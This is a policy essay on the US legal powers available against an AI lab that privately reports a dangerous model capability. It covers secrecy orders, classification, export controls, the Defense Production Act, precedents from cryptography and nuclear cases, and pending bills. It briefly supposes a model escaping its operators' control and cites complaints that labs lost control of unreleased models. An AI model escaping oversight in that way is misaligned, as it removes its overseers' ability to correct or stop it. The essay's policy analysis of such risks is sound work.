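Suppose an American lab finds that an unreleased model can take over the control systems of power stations. The lab tells CAISI what the model did in tests, but not how it trained the model. The lab has filed no patent application, and nobody outside the company has used the model. Officials might want to keep the finding secret, delay the release, obtain the model, or stop the lab from running it.

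| Power | Trigger | Speed | Reasons required | Route to court | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | A patent application | Weeks to months | An agency's opinion that disclosure would do harm | Appeal to the Commerce Secretary; lawsuits mostly over money | For damage and government use |
| Ordinary classification | Government ownership, production or control | Up to 30 days for a contractor's submission | Officials must be able to describe the damage | The order creates no enforceable rights | None in the order |
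| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear content | Automatic, but officials must decide on private information in writing | A public notice, which can omit the details | The government seeks an injunction, which the lab can contest | Discretionary awards for some reported inventions |
| Export letter | An export, including release to foreign staff | Hours | A stated risk, with no hearing first | Narrow: claims that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution | None |
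| Defense Production Act | A finding that the order serves national defence | Days | The finding | Comply under protest and seek a restraining order | Payment for what the government buys |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency with a foreign source, and a foreign interest in the transaction | Immediate once declared | A public declaration | A suit claiming that the president exceeded the Act | None in the Act |
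| Supply-chain designation | Supplying the government | Days to weeks | A finding of risk | A suit against the agency | None for lost business |

### Patents and ordinary classification

The Invention Secrecy Act doesn't apply to the power-station report, because there is no patent application for the Commissioner of Patents to keep secret. That would change if the lab tried to patent its training method or an attack that the model had devised. A secrecy order would then cover the invention in the application, but might not cover a bare statement that the model is dangerous. A lab that stays quiet at an agency's request without having filed an application can't claim compensation under the Act, so it bears any losses itself.

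Ordinary classification doesn't cover the report either, at least at first, because the government doesn't own, produce or control the lab's findings. An agency can classify its own memo about the findings, but that doesn't make the lab's copy of them secret.

A company that already does classified work may discover something outside any classified contract and believe it should be secret. Under eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, the company must then protect the information as though it were classified and send it to an interested agency. Under the Obama administration's order, the agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A cleared lab that reports a danger and says it may need classifying must therefore keep the information secret while the agency decides.

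The agency can't necessarily make that silence permanent. The regulation lists two conditions for classifying a contractor's independent work and, as written, seems to require both. The work must incorporate classified information that the company had already seen, and the government must at least partly own, produce or control the work. NASA's rules, as reproduced by Chan Robles, cover a case where an agency is worried but lacks jurisdiction. If NASA declines to fund a private proposal but thinks it should be secret, it advises the company to protect the proposal and finds another agency to give an opinion.

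But a lab can quite easily bring its work within these conditions. If CAISI's testers use secret intelligence about power stations to design their tests, their results are government-produced and may contain classified material. The classified hacking test in the June 2026 order could likewise leave a lab unable to publish its own model's score. A contract can have a similar effect if the government pays for the research or acquires rights in it. A researcher with a clearance who has read secret material may also struggle to show that a later idea does not draw on it. Walter Tuchman's clearance may have had a similar effect at IBM.

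The Obama order doesn't define "control". An agency might argue that it controls a model if it holds a copy on its own computers, but this argument seems weak, since having a copy gives it no authority over the original. The order also bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition, and from classifying basic research with no clear relation to national security. A contractor who objects to a classification can go to an interagency panel if the agency hasn't answered within 120 days, but has to keep the information secret in the meantime.

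### If the danger is nuclear

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover power-station controls, but if the model had designed a working nuclear weapon, the design would be Restricted Data even though no government employee had seen it. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that a model that gives instructions for a bomb may be illegally communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. Officials could then subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs.

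The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey, describes two further options. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a violation before it happens, and the Energy Department might try to require permits for models that seem likely to produce Restricted Data. The survey considered this unlikely, partly because the government would have trouble proving that a lab had "reason to believe" its model would harm the United States or help another country. A confidential report that a model can design a bomb would make that easier to prove, because it would show that the lab knew about the capability. It wouldn't prove that the lab expected anyone to misuse the model.

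Classifying private nuclear information still requires a personal decision by the energy secretary or deputy secretary, as happened with SILEX. Under the rules in the eCFR, they cannot delegate that decision. No equivalent secrecy law covers biological or chemical weapons. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could sue to block a release on the theory that the lab was knowingly helping weapon makers, but it knows of no precedent for such a suit.

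### Export law inside the laboratory

Export law could apply to the lab in the example even though it has no foreign users. If the lab employs foreign researchers who aren't permanent residents, giving them the weights may be a deemed export. The Commerce Department could send an is-informed letter on the day it reads the report, and those researchers would have to stop until they had a licence. The lab has no customers, so it wouldn't matter here whether a foreign customer's use of a model is an export.

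The report could also help the department justify the letter. The letter has to identify a risk, such as use by a foreign military intelligence service, and the lab's report describes what such a service could do with the model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini makes a related point about the voluntary review scheme. The June order's disclaimer doesn't mention export controls, and a model that officials designate as "covered" is a strong candidate for them. A lab that asks for this designation may therefore help justify a licence requirement.

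The letter wouldn't stop American employees from working on the model. It probably wouldn't stop the lab from announcing the danger either, because the rules generally exempt information that its owner has published without restriction. The Institute for Law & AI reads the rules as generally exempting free, open-source software too. If that exemption covers model weights, the lab could escape the controls by releasing the model to everybody.

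Congress exempted most export decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies, so the lab would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. HSF Kramer, another law firm, thinks cooperation may get faster results than litigation, and it would be hard for any lawsuit to get a result faster than Anthropic's 18 days.

### Defence production, emergencies and supply chains

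Two parts of the Defense Production Act could affect the lab. Title VII, which Biden used, lets the government demand information. Officials could use it to make a voluntary report compulsory and ask for everything the lab had left out. Title I is much stronger. It lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers', require companies to accept contracts, and allocate their goods and services.

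In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) examined Title I of the Act after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened on 24 February to use it. Hegseth wanted Claude without Anthropic's limits on military use, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. Rozenshtein concluded that much depends on whether the government demands a product the company already sells. Existing regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

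The lab in the example would therefore be safer for having released nothing, because nobody can yet buy the model. The government could fall back on the allocation power, whose wording is very broad, but presidents have barely used it since the Korean War. The Institute for Law & AI imagines officials ordering labs that fail safety requirements to give priority to work other than dangerous models, and calls this unprecedentedly aggressive. Refusing an order is a crime, so a lab would probably comply and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. (Congress had extended the Act only to September 2026, so the lab's lawyers would first have to check whether it was still in force.)

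Emergency economic powers fit the example badly. The president must declare an emergency that arises wholly or substantially abroad, and can then control only transactions that involve a foreign interest. A discovery that an American company makes in its own building is not a foreign emergency and involves no foreign interest. Officials could invoke the emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama declared in 2015, but that would at most let them block foreign customers or investors. The Supreme Court's recent decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs also makes judges less likely to accept a broad reading of these powers. A review on Lawfare, a legal site, rejects these powers as a basis for compulsory vetting, along with a 1934 communications law that lets the president seize certain radio equipment.

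A supply-chain designation keeps a company out of government work, but it doesn't stop a release or silence anyone. The main defence statute on these designations targets sabotage by an adversary, and a lab that volunteers a warning doesn't seem to fit that description. Rozenshtein calls the attempt to designate Anthropic "legally dubious". The attempt was also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's other threat, since a company can hardly be both a danger to the Pentagon's supplies and so essential that the Pentagon must compel it to sell.

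### Limits on silencing a lab

If an agency had the power to forbid the lab to publish its findings, the First Amendment would be the next obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish a direct ban on publishing research from a licensing system for releasing models. They expect courts to treat the ban as a classic prior restraint, lawful only if publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Licensing has a better chance of being upheld if Congress authorises it and gives developers procedural safeguards. They also think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which people can't read.

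In the example, a court might well uphold a ban on publishing working instructions for an attack on power stations, because an attacker could use them immediately. A ban on saying that the model had succeeded would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but it is a less secure precedent than it looks, because no appeals court ever ruled on the Act's use against *The Progressive*.

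### Trade secrets and public records

The Constitution also limits what officials can do with a report once they have it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. It held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it discloses them or lets competitors benefit from them.

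Monsanto's right to compensation depended on the law in force when it submitted each batch of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that guarantee. It had no such claim for data submitted before 1972, because the law then didn't guarantee confidentiality, or after 1978, because companies then had notice of how the agency might use their data. Monsanto also couldn't block the disclosure in advance, because it could sue for compensation afterwards.

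A lab should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality before it reports. The promise would help if officials passed the lab's methods to a competitor, but not much if they ordered the lab to keep quiet, because silence preserves a trade secret. To recover sales lost to a delayed launch, the lab would have to show that the restriction itself amounted to taking its property. That case is much harder to win, because governments often reduce the value of a business by regulating it without compensating it.

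Public-records law poses less of a risk. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019, the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers information that a company customarily keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. A separate law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without authority. But the exemption applies to requests from the public, so it doesn't stop CAISI from showing a report to the export bureau.

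### Too weak for an emergency?

In May, a commentator in The Washington Times (2026) called the federal tool kit "nearly empty" because no agency could review a model before release and no statute defined what was too dangerous to release. The Institute for Law & AI had concluded in 2024 that existing powers could not support full oversight of frontier AI. In July, however, after the export controls on Anthropic, the Cato Institute (2026) argued that the White House needed only some legal tool to retaliate against a company, and that few checks on those tools remained.

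Each view is right about a different problem. Officials can badly damage a company that needs foreign staff, foreign customers or federal contracts, and Campus Technology also lists research funding and access to infrastructure programmes as sources of leverage. But if the lab in the example kept running its model on its own computers with American staff, none of these powers would clearly let officials make it stop. In an emergency, such as a model escaping its operators' control, officials would have to persuade the lab or rely on a strained reading of a statute and hope that a judge accepted it.

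Waiting for a model's release may make things worse. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, warns that action after release won't always work, particularly against open models, which anyone can copy. The administration's voluntary framework reportedly excludes open models. According to Spencer Fane, two members of Congress released a 269-page draft bill in June that would require reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, along with independent verification. Officials would learn of more dangers under a reporting duty, but they would still need a legal power to act on them.

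## What the precedents predict for AI labs that report confidentially

Seventeen episodes are documented well enough to compare. "None" under "Trigger" means officials are not known to have used a legal power, though they may have had one.

| Case | How the state learned | Trigger | Response | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's chain reaction, 1934 | Patent filing and an offer to the military | Patent application | War Office refused; Admiralty kept it secret | 13 years | Britain published the patent |
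| Brueckner's laser fusion, 1969 | Brueckner told the Atomic Energy Commission | Nuclear content | Order to stop, then permission to work in secret | Months for the stop; over 20 years for some of the secrecy | Partial declassification |
| IBM's Lucifer cipher, 1971 | Patent filing | Patent application | Secrecy order | 28 days | Government lifted it |
| IBM's attack on ciphers, 1974 | IBM was working with the NSA | None clear | Request for silence | About 16 years | Outsiders rediscovered it |
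| Davida's cipher device and Nicolai's scrambler, 1977 | Patent filings | Patent application | Secrecy orders | 8 weeks; almost 6 months | Officials gave way after press coverage |
| *The Progressive*'s article, 1979 | Magazine sent it for checking | Nuclear content | Injunction | 6 months | A newspaper printed much the same facts |
| Shamir's identity proof, 1986 | Patent filing | Patent application | Secrecy order | Under 5 months | Government lifted it after calls to the NSA |
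| Merkle's ciphers, 1989 | Xerox sent the paper for review | None | Request not to publish | Until July 1989 | An outsider posted the paper online |
| Zimmermann's PGP, 1991 | Public release | Export | Criminal investigation | Almost 3 years | Prosecutors dropped it |
| Bernstein's Snuffle, 1992 | Request for a ruling | Export | Licence requirement | Over 7 years | Government relaxed the rules |
| SILEX enrichment, 2001 | Officials had known for years | Nuclear content | Classification | No public end | – |
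| AI labs' safety reports, 2023–25 | Compulsory reports | None | No known restriction | – | Trump revoked the duty to report |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Private briefings | None | Objection to adding 70 organisations | About a month | Anthropic widened access |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Joint testing, then Amazon's warning | Export | Licence requirement | 18 days | Anthropic added a filter and made promises |
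| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Preview for officials | None | Request for a limited launch | 12 days | Officials approved a wide launch |
| Lattice attack, November 2026 | Anthropic showed it to officials | None | No known restriction | – | Anthropic published it |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, 2026 | Private reports | None known | Reported request to pause research | Since about October | Continuing in early December |

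### Four explanations

Telling the state about an invention isn't enough by itself to bring on control. The War Office turned Szilard down, and Farag, who asked for a secrecy order on a way to enrich uranium, never got one. The Commerce Department isn't known to have restricted any lab over the reports that President Biden required. The NSA returned 33 of the first 35 academic papers it reviewed without asking for changes. Zimmermann, by contrast, told officials nothing and still spent almost three years under investigation.

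Disclosure makes early control possible, but officials usually don't use the opportunity. OpenAI had just shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do when they asked the company to limit the launch, and they might not have asked otherwise. They also couldn't have asked anyone to pause research they had never heard of.

Perhaps control follows when a disclosure coincides with a legal trigger. Officials used their legal powers in all ten rows of the table with a trigger. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table omits the hundreds of thousands of patent applications a year that go through without restriction. The pattern is also partly true by definition, since a secrecy order requires an application. The seven rows without a clear trigger are a better test. In five of them, officials asked for a restriction anyway, and the companies seem to have complied, at least for a while.

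Those companies all had other reasons to keep officials happy. IBM wanted to supply the federal standard, Xerox needed export licences, and OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. A trigger seems to determine whether officials give an order or make a request, but it is a poor predictor of whether they act.

Whether an invention threatens something an agency relies on is a better guide. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages, the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep bomb designs scarce, and in June 2026 officials wanted time to strengthen the government's own computers. But some cases don't fit this pattern well either. The NSA's reviewers approved the grant that led to RSA because they didn't see the threat. A middle manager had Davida's device placed under a secrecy order without realising that the material was already public. The Army asked for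 the order on Shamir's proof, and the NSA apparently helped to get it lifted. Anthropic's lattice attack reduced confidence in the standards that the government is telling everyone to adopt, yet no official is known to have objected to its publication.

A fair test would settle in advance what counts as a threat, because it is too easy to find something afterward that an agency relied on. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two ways to define a threat. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive ability counts as a threat even if every competing model has it.

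Much weaker models could reproduce the demonstration in Amazon's report, which should have mattered to officials in June if they were taking the incremental-risk approach. It doesn't seem to have mattered much, although they said their own tests had found something worse. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the capability-based approach because it is easier to administer when nobody has to know what every other model can do. There is also a serious argument for this approach, which is that a capability can't be recalled once it has spread. But it makes candour riskier for a lab, because nearly every frontier model can do something that an official could call sensitive.

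The June controls probably weren't only the result of officials' feud with Anthropic, because two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI, with which they had no such feud, to hold back its model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't very frightened of Anthropic's model and wanted to hurt the company. Willison (2026) recommended an Axios article that blamed personality clashes. Bad relations may explain why Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline while OpenAI got to negotiate.

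The remaining explanation is that public release prompts intervention more than private reports do. It fits Fable 5 and PGP, but officials intervened over Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and the cryptographic findings before any general release. In the older cases, release mostly weakened government control. Secrecy orders on Davida and Shamir made little sense once other people could read their work, and a newspaper ended the case against *The Progressive* by printing Hansen's letter. Although release ends control over an idea that anyone can copy, the government can still control a released model that runs on its maker's servers, as Anthropic's customers found on the evening of 12 June.

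The best account combines these explanations. Officials act mostly when somebody in an agency sees a threat. They give orders when they have a trigger and make requests when they don't, and a release defeats them only if others can copy the invention. This account still doesn't fit the orders on Davida and Shamir well. It also has three adjustable parts, so it ought to fit seventeen cases fairly well even if it is wrong.

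### The cases nobody hears about

These seventeen cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that 100 inventors each report something to an agency. The agency ignores 85 of them, permanently silences 12 without publicity, and tries to silence three more, who go to the newspapers and win. A historian who found only the three public cases would conclude that reporting always leads to an attempt at control and that the attempt always fails. In this example, the agency tried to control 15 per cent of the inventors and succeeded with four-fifths of those.

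Those numbers are invented, but the few complete counts suggest that control is rare. The Patent Office imposed one John Doe order for every 26,000 applications in fiscal 2025, and the NSA left nearly all of those 35 papers alone. There is no comparable count of how often control works. The best example is IBM's long silence, which might have remained a rumour if Coppersmith hadn't written about it.

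Government control will therefore probably follow a typical report less often than the famous cases suggest, and last longer when it does. But a frontier lab's most serious reports, such as one that a model can break into power stations, are more like the few inventions that worried an agency, and nobody outside government knows how often the government imposed control on those.

Few of these disputes reach a final judgment, which distorts the legal record as well. *Export Control*, a history of the American rules, contends that the government was virtually certain to lose the hydrogen bomb case and avoided defeat by having it dismissed as moot. "Virtually certain" seems too strong, since the only judge who ruled on the injunction had sided with the government. But the government also relaxed its encryption rules before the Bernstein rehearing and withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models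 within days of a customer's lawsuit. Each time, the next inventor faced a legal power that no appeals court had properly tested.

Leaks may reduce the bias for AI, because hundreds of reporters now cover a handful of companies. The government's private discussions with the labs about cryptography began in the summer of 2026 and were public by December. Other requests may well not be public yet.

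### How AI changes the odds

In the 1980s, the NSA had to deal with hundreds of cryptographers, and one of them was enough to defeat a request for silence. In 2026, it could reportedly pause much of the leading work by asking three companies. Large companies can also make their staff keep a promise of silence. The NSA can therefore get silence more easily by asking for it, though a single employee can still leak the work, as Merkle's reviewer did.

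Those companies also depend on the government more than any university did. The James Madison Institute argues that if the White House vets models before release, it controls the labs' access to revenue and can extract concessions from them. These may be harmless at first, but officials could later use the same leverage to restrict speech. There is some evidence that the government can extract concessions. While trying to restore Fable 5, Anthropic offered research teams and computing power for the government's priorities, which had no obvious connection with a jailbreak.

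Independent discovery, however, makes secrecy less effective. IBM's attack on ciphers stayed out of the open literature for about sixteen years, but Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in current cryptography within months. If one lab can find something with a new model, another can probably find it with its own next model, so an agency that asks for silence gains much less time than it used to.

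Remote access makes a model easier for officials to control. Once PGP was on the internet, the government could punish Zimmermann but couldn't get the program back. A hosted model stays under its maker's control, so officials can wait until after launch to restrict it. In the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s, neither Bernstein's case nor Junger's settled whether officials could require a licence. Hoefer is therefore too generous to the government in thinking that the debates after those lawsuits settled that officials can control intangible code, but is right that the new difficulty is applying export rules to a continuously available service.

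The state also wants to use these models. Officials who put a secrecy order on a voice scrambler in 1978 only needed to keep it off the market, while the NSA was using Mythos within two weeks of its announcement. A Semafor column argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the real purpose of the unpublished review framework is to give the government a head start on coming capabilities, including offensive hacking. If so, officials have less reason to stop a lab from building a model and more reason to decide who else gets it. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of one political party's national committee becoming a "trusted partner" before an election when the other party's doesn't.

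### What to expect, and what would refute it

Two forecasts from June show how hard prediction is. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation recalls arguing, when Trump signed the order, that its voluntary testing programme was really involuntary preapproval. That forecast has held up well. An article in Just Security argued that the courts would immediately block any permit system without plausible statutory backing. Officials instead used an export statute and then private requests, and no court has ruled on either.

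If a lab shows officials a model that is clearly better at hacking than anything on the market, the officials will probably ask for a limited launch first, probably lasting weeks. Anthropic waited 18 days and OpenAI 12. The prediction would be wrong if officials examined two or three such models in a row and let each go straight to the public, or held one back for more than six months. It may be difficult to check, because the framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026) reviewed it in October in *The Many Open Questions*. A lab that expects the request may also plan a limited launch of its own, and outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had asked for it.

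The government is most likely to ask a lab for silence when a finding would work against systems that the government uses and can't replace quickly. The lab will usually agree, since its own systems are often exposed too. But the silence should be far shorter than IBM's. Given how quickly two labs made separate discoveries, somebody outside the American government's reach will probably publish a comparable attack on the unnamed algorithms before 2030, when the first federal replacement deadlines arrive. If nobody has by then, either the discovery was much harder than it looks or secrecy works better than this record suggests.

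Early government access to models will probably become routine, and the agencies that test a model will also want to use it. A published rule barring testers from using a model operationally before customers can would be strong evidence against this prediction. So would a case in which a lab refused the NSA early access, launched on schedule and faced no consequences.

Advocates of disclosure worry most about the prediction that labs will report less. OpenAI's experience shows the incentive to do so. So far, however, the visible response has been the opposite. Anthropic has promised faster reports on jailbreaks and earlier access to its models. Lutnick's approval of the company in September suggests that cooperation helps, at least for a company already in trouble.

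Labs are more likely to become less candid than to file fewer reports. A lab can report every month and still describe an alarming result vaguely, or finish its launch preparations before the meeting. How officials first hear of serious problems would be a useful sign. If they increasingly hear from rivals, customers or journalists, as they heard of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon, the labs are probably holding back. If nearly all serious problems are reported by the lab concerned, even after further restrictions, the fear that restrictions lead labs to conceal problems is exaggerated.

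Publishing first should appeal mainly to people with nothing to license. It worked for Zimmermann because users had their own copies, and an academic with a new attack or a company that gives away a model's weights is in much the same position. A lab that sells access gains little from publishing first, since officials can still restrict the service. This prediction would be wrong if a leading lab released a major cryptographic attack without telling the NSA beforehand.

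### Whether control makes rivals race

A foreign government deciding whether to fund a costly search compares the cost with *pV*, where *p* is the chance of success and *V* is the value of success. If an American announcement raises its estimate of *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, the search is worth up to nine times as much. The NSA's warning in December may have had roughly this effect, even though it contained no method.

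Withholding the measurement on graphite probably slowed the German atomic project, which was already under way. But the absence of journal articles alerted Flerov when the Soviet project had barely begun. Keeping details secret can therefore slow a rival already doing the research, but if the secrecy is noticeable, it may prompt another country to start. China already has advanced AI labs, so it generally resembles the German case more than the Soviet one, though this may not hold for a particular line of research.

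Control could also help rivals commercially. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk consultancy, warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign sales. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, connects the American system to AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to rely on AI that no foreign government can switch off. Many governments had only an abstract interest in this before June, but it became a concrete concern after an American letter cut off every foreign user in one evening. Conner adds that it is still unclear whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with allied governments.

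One argument for government control of AI labs is that it would reassure rival governments. A government that can't restrain its own companies can't credibly promise another government that they will slow down. Knowing what the labs are building is also a first step towards a verifiable agreement. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop the tools to pace automated AI development. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop their successors by themselves.

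This seems right about published limits that also apply to the government. It is much less convincing about the system of 2026, in which the rules are secret and the NSA used a model that the public couldn't have. To Beijing, that must look quite like a weapons programme. The present arrangement probably makes rivals hurry more, although they were already hurrying and the extra effect may be small. Evidence that Chinese officials had responded to American restrictions by placing comparable limits on their own labs would count against this conclusion.

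### Safeguards and the bills in Congress

Congress could change all of these incentives. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, included more of the obvious safeguards than existing law does. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written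 finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for every order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.

The time limits would have changed nothing in Anthropic's case, because 18 days is well within 45. The definition of risk might have mattered more, because it covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". This is close to Hoefer's incremental-risk approach. If weaker public models could do what the jailbreak did, the Secretary would have struggled to justify a final order.

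The July version also made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary could try to avoid this limit by citing foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in his letter, and arguing that this is a different ground.

Requests would also fall outside the Act's safeguards. OpenAI's limited launch involved no order, and as far as anyone knows, neither did the pause in cryptographic research, so the time limits and hearings would not have applied. The Center for American Progress wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". If that included requests, it would cover most of what happened in 2026. A more modest rule would require officials to put each request in writing, with an expiry date,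 and send a confidential copy to the relevant committees of Congress.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. AI labs would then be in the same position as patent applicants, because a single filing would both inform the government and give it the power to refuse. That would end most of the uncertainty about voluntary reports on models intended for the market. A lab that wanted to use a model only internally would have less reason to file.

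The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before both internal and external use. Officials would see most of the models' dangerous abilities for themselves, so a lab would have less to gain from a vague report. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to Hashim and colleagues, the emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months.

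*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and a "targeted" emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that officials will have to judge under pressure what evidence meets such standards. The Department of Homeland Security would face the same difficulty under the AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill that would let it order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). Officials had this problem with the Fable 5 jailbreak in June.

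Compensation gets little attention. Trahan's July summary includes no payment for a developer whose model turns out to be safe, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. One argument for compensation is that an agency that had to pay for each week of delay would presumably ask for fewer weeks. But paying a company to withhold a product that really is dangerous seems perverse, so a sensible scheme might pay only if a later hearing found the restriction unjustified. The history of the Invention Secrecy Act suggests the company should not have to prove what its customers would have spent.

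The most direct way to protect candid reporting is to send reports to a recipient that can't restrict the model. California's emergency office already roughly fits that description, whereas CAISI belongs to the department that took Fable 5 offline. In July, Schiff and several Republican and Democratic colleagues proposed another route, a bill that would make it easier for labs to share information about security threats with one another (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

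The July FRONTIER Act contained a partial version of this separation. The largest developers would have had to give full access to their records to independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations would have had to refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, but could have dealt with lesser problems themselves. The separation was far from complete because large developers would also have had to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, directly to an under secretary in the same department.

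There is a good objection to making the recipient too weak. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, and asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. A recipient with no power might also learn that a model was about to cause a disaster and be unable to act. A duty to refer imminent dangers, like the 72-hour rule, seems a fair answer to that.

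Compulsory reporting would address part of the groups' complaint. A bill introduced in the House on 25 June, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. But a company can satisfy a reporting duty with a carefully worded report that raises no alarm, and it would have strong reason to do so if whoever received the report could take its product off the market. Of the three main bills, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards solving this problem, since its evaluators could run the tests themselves.
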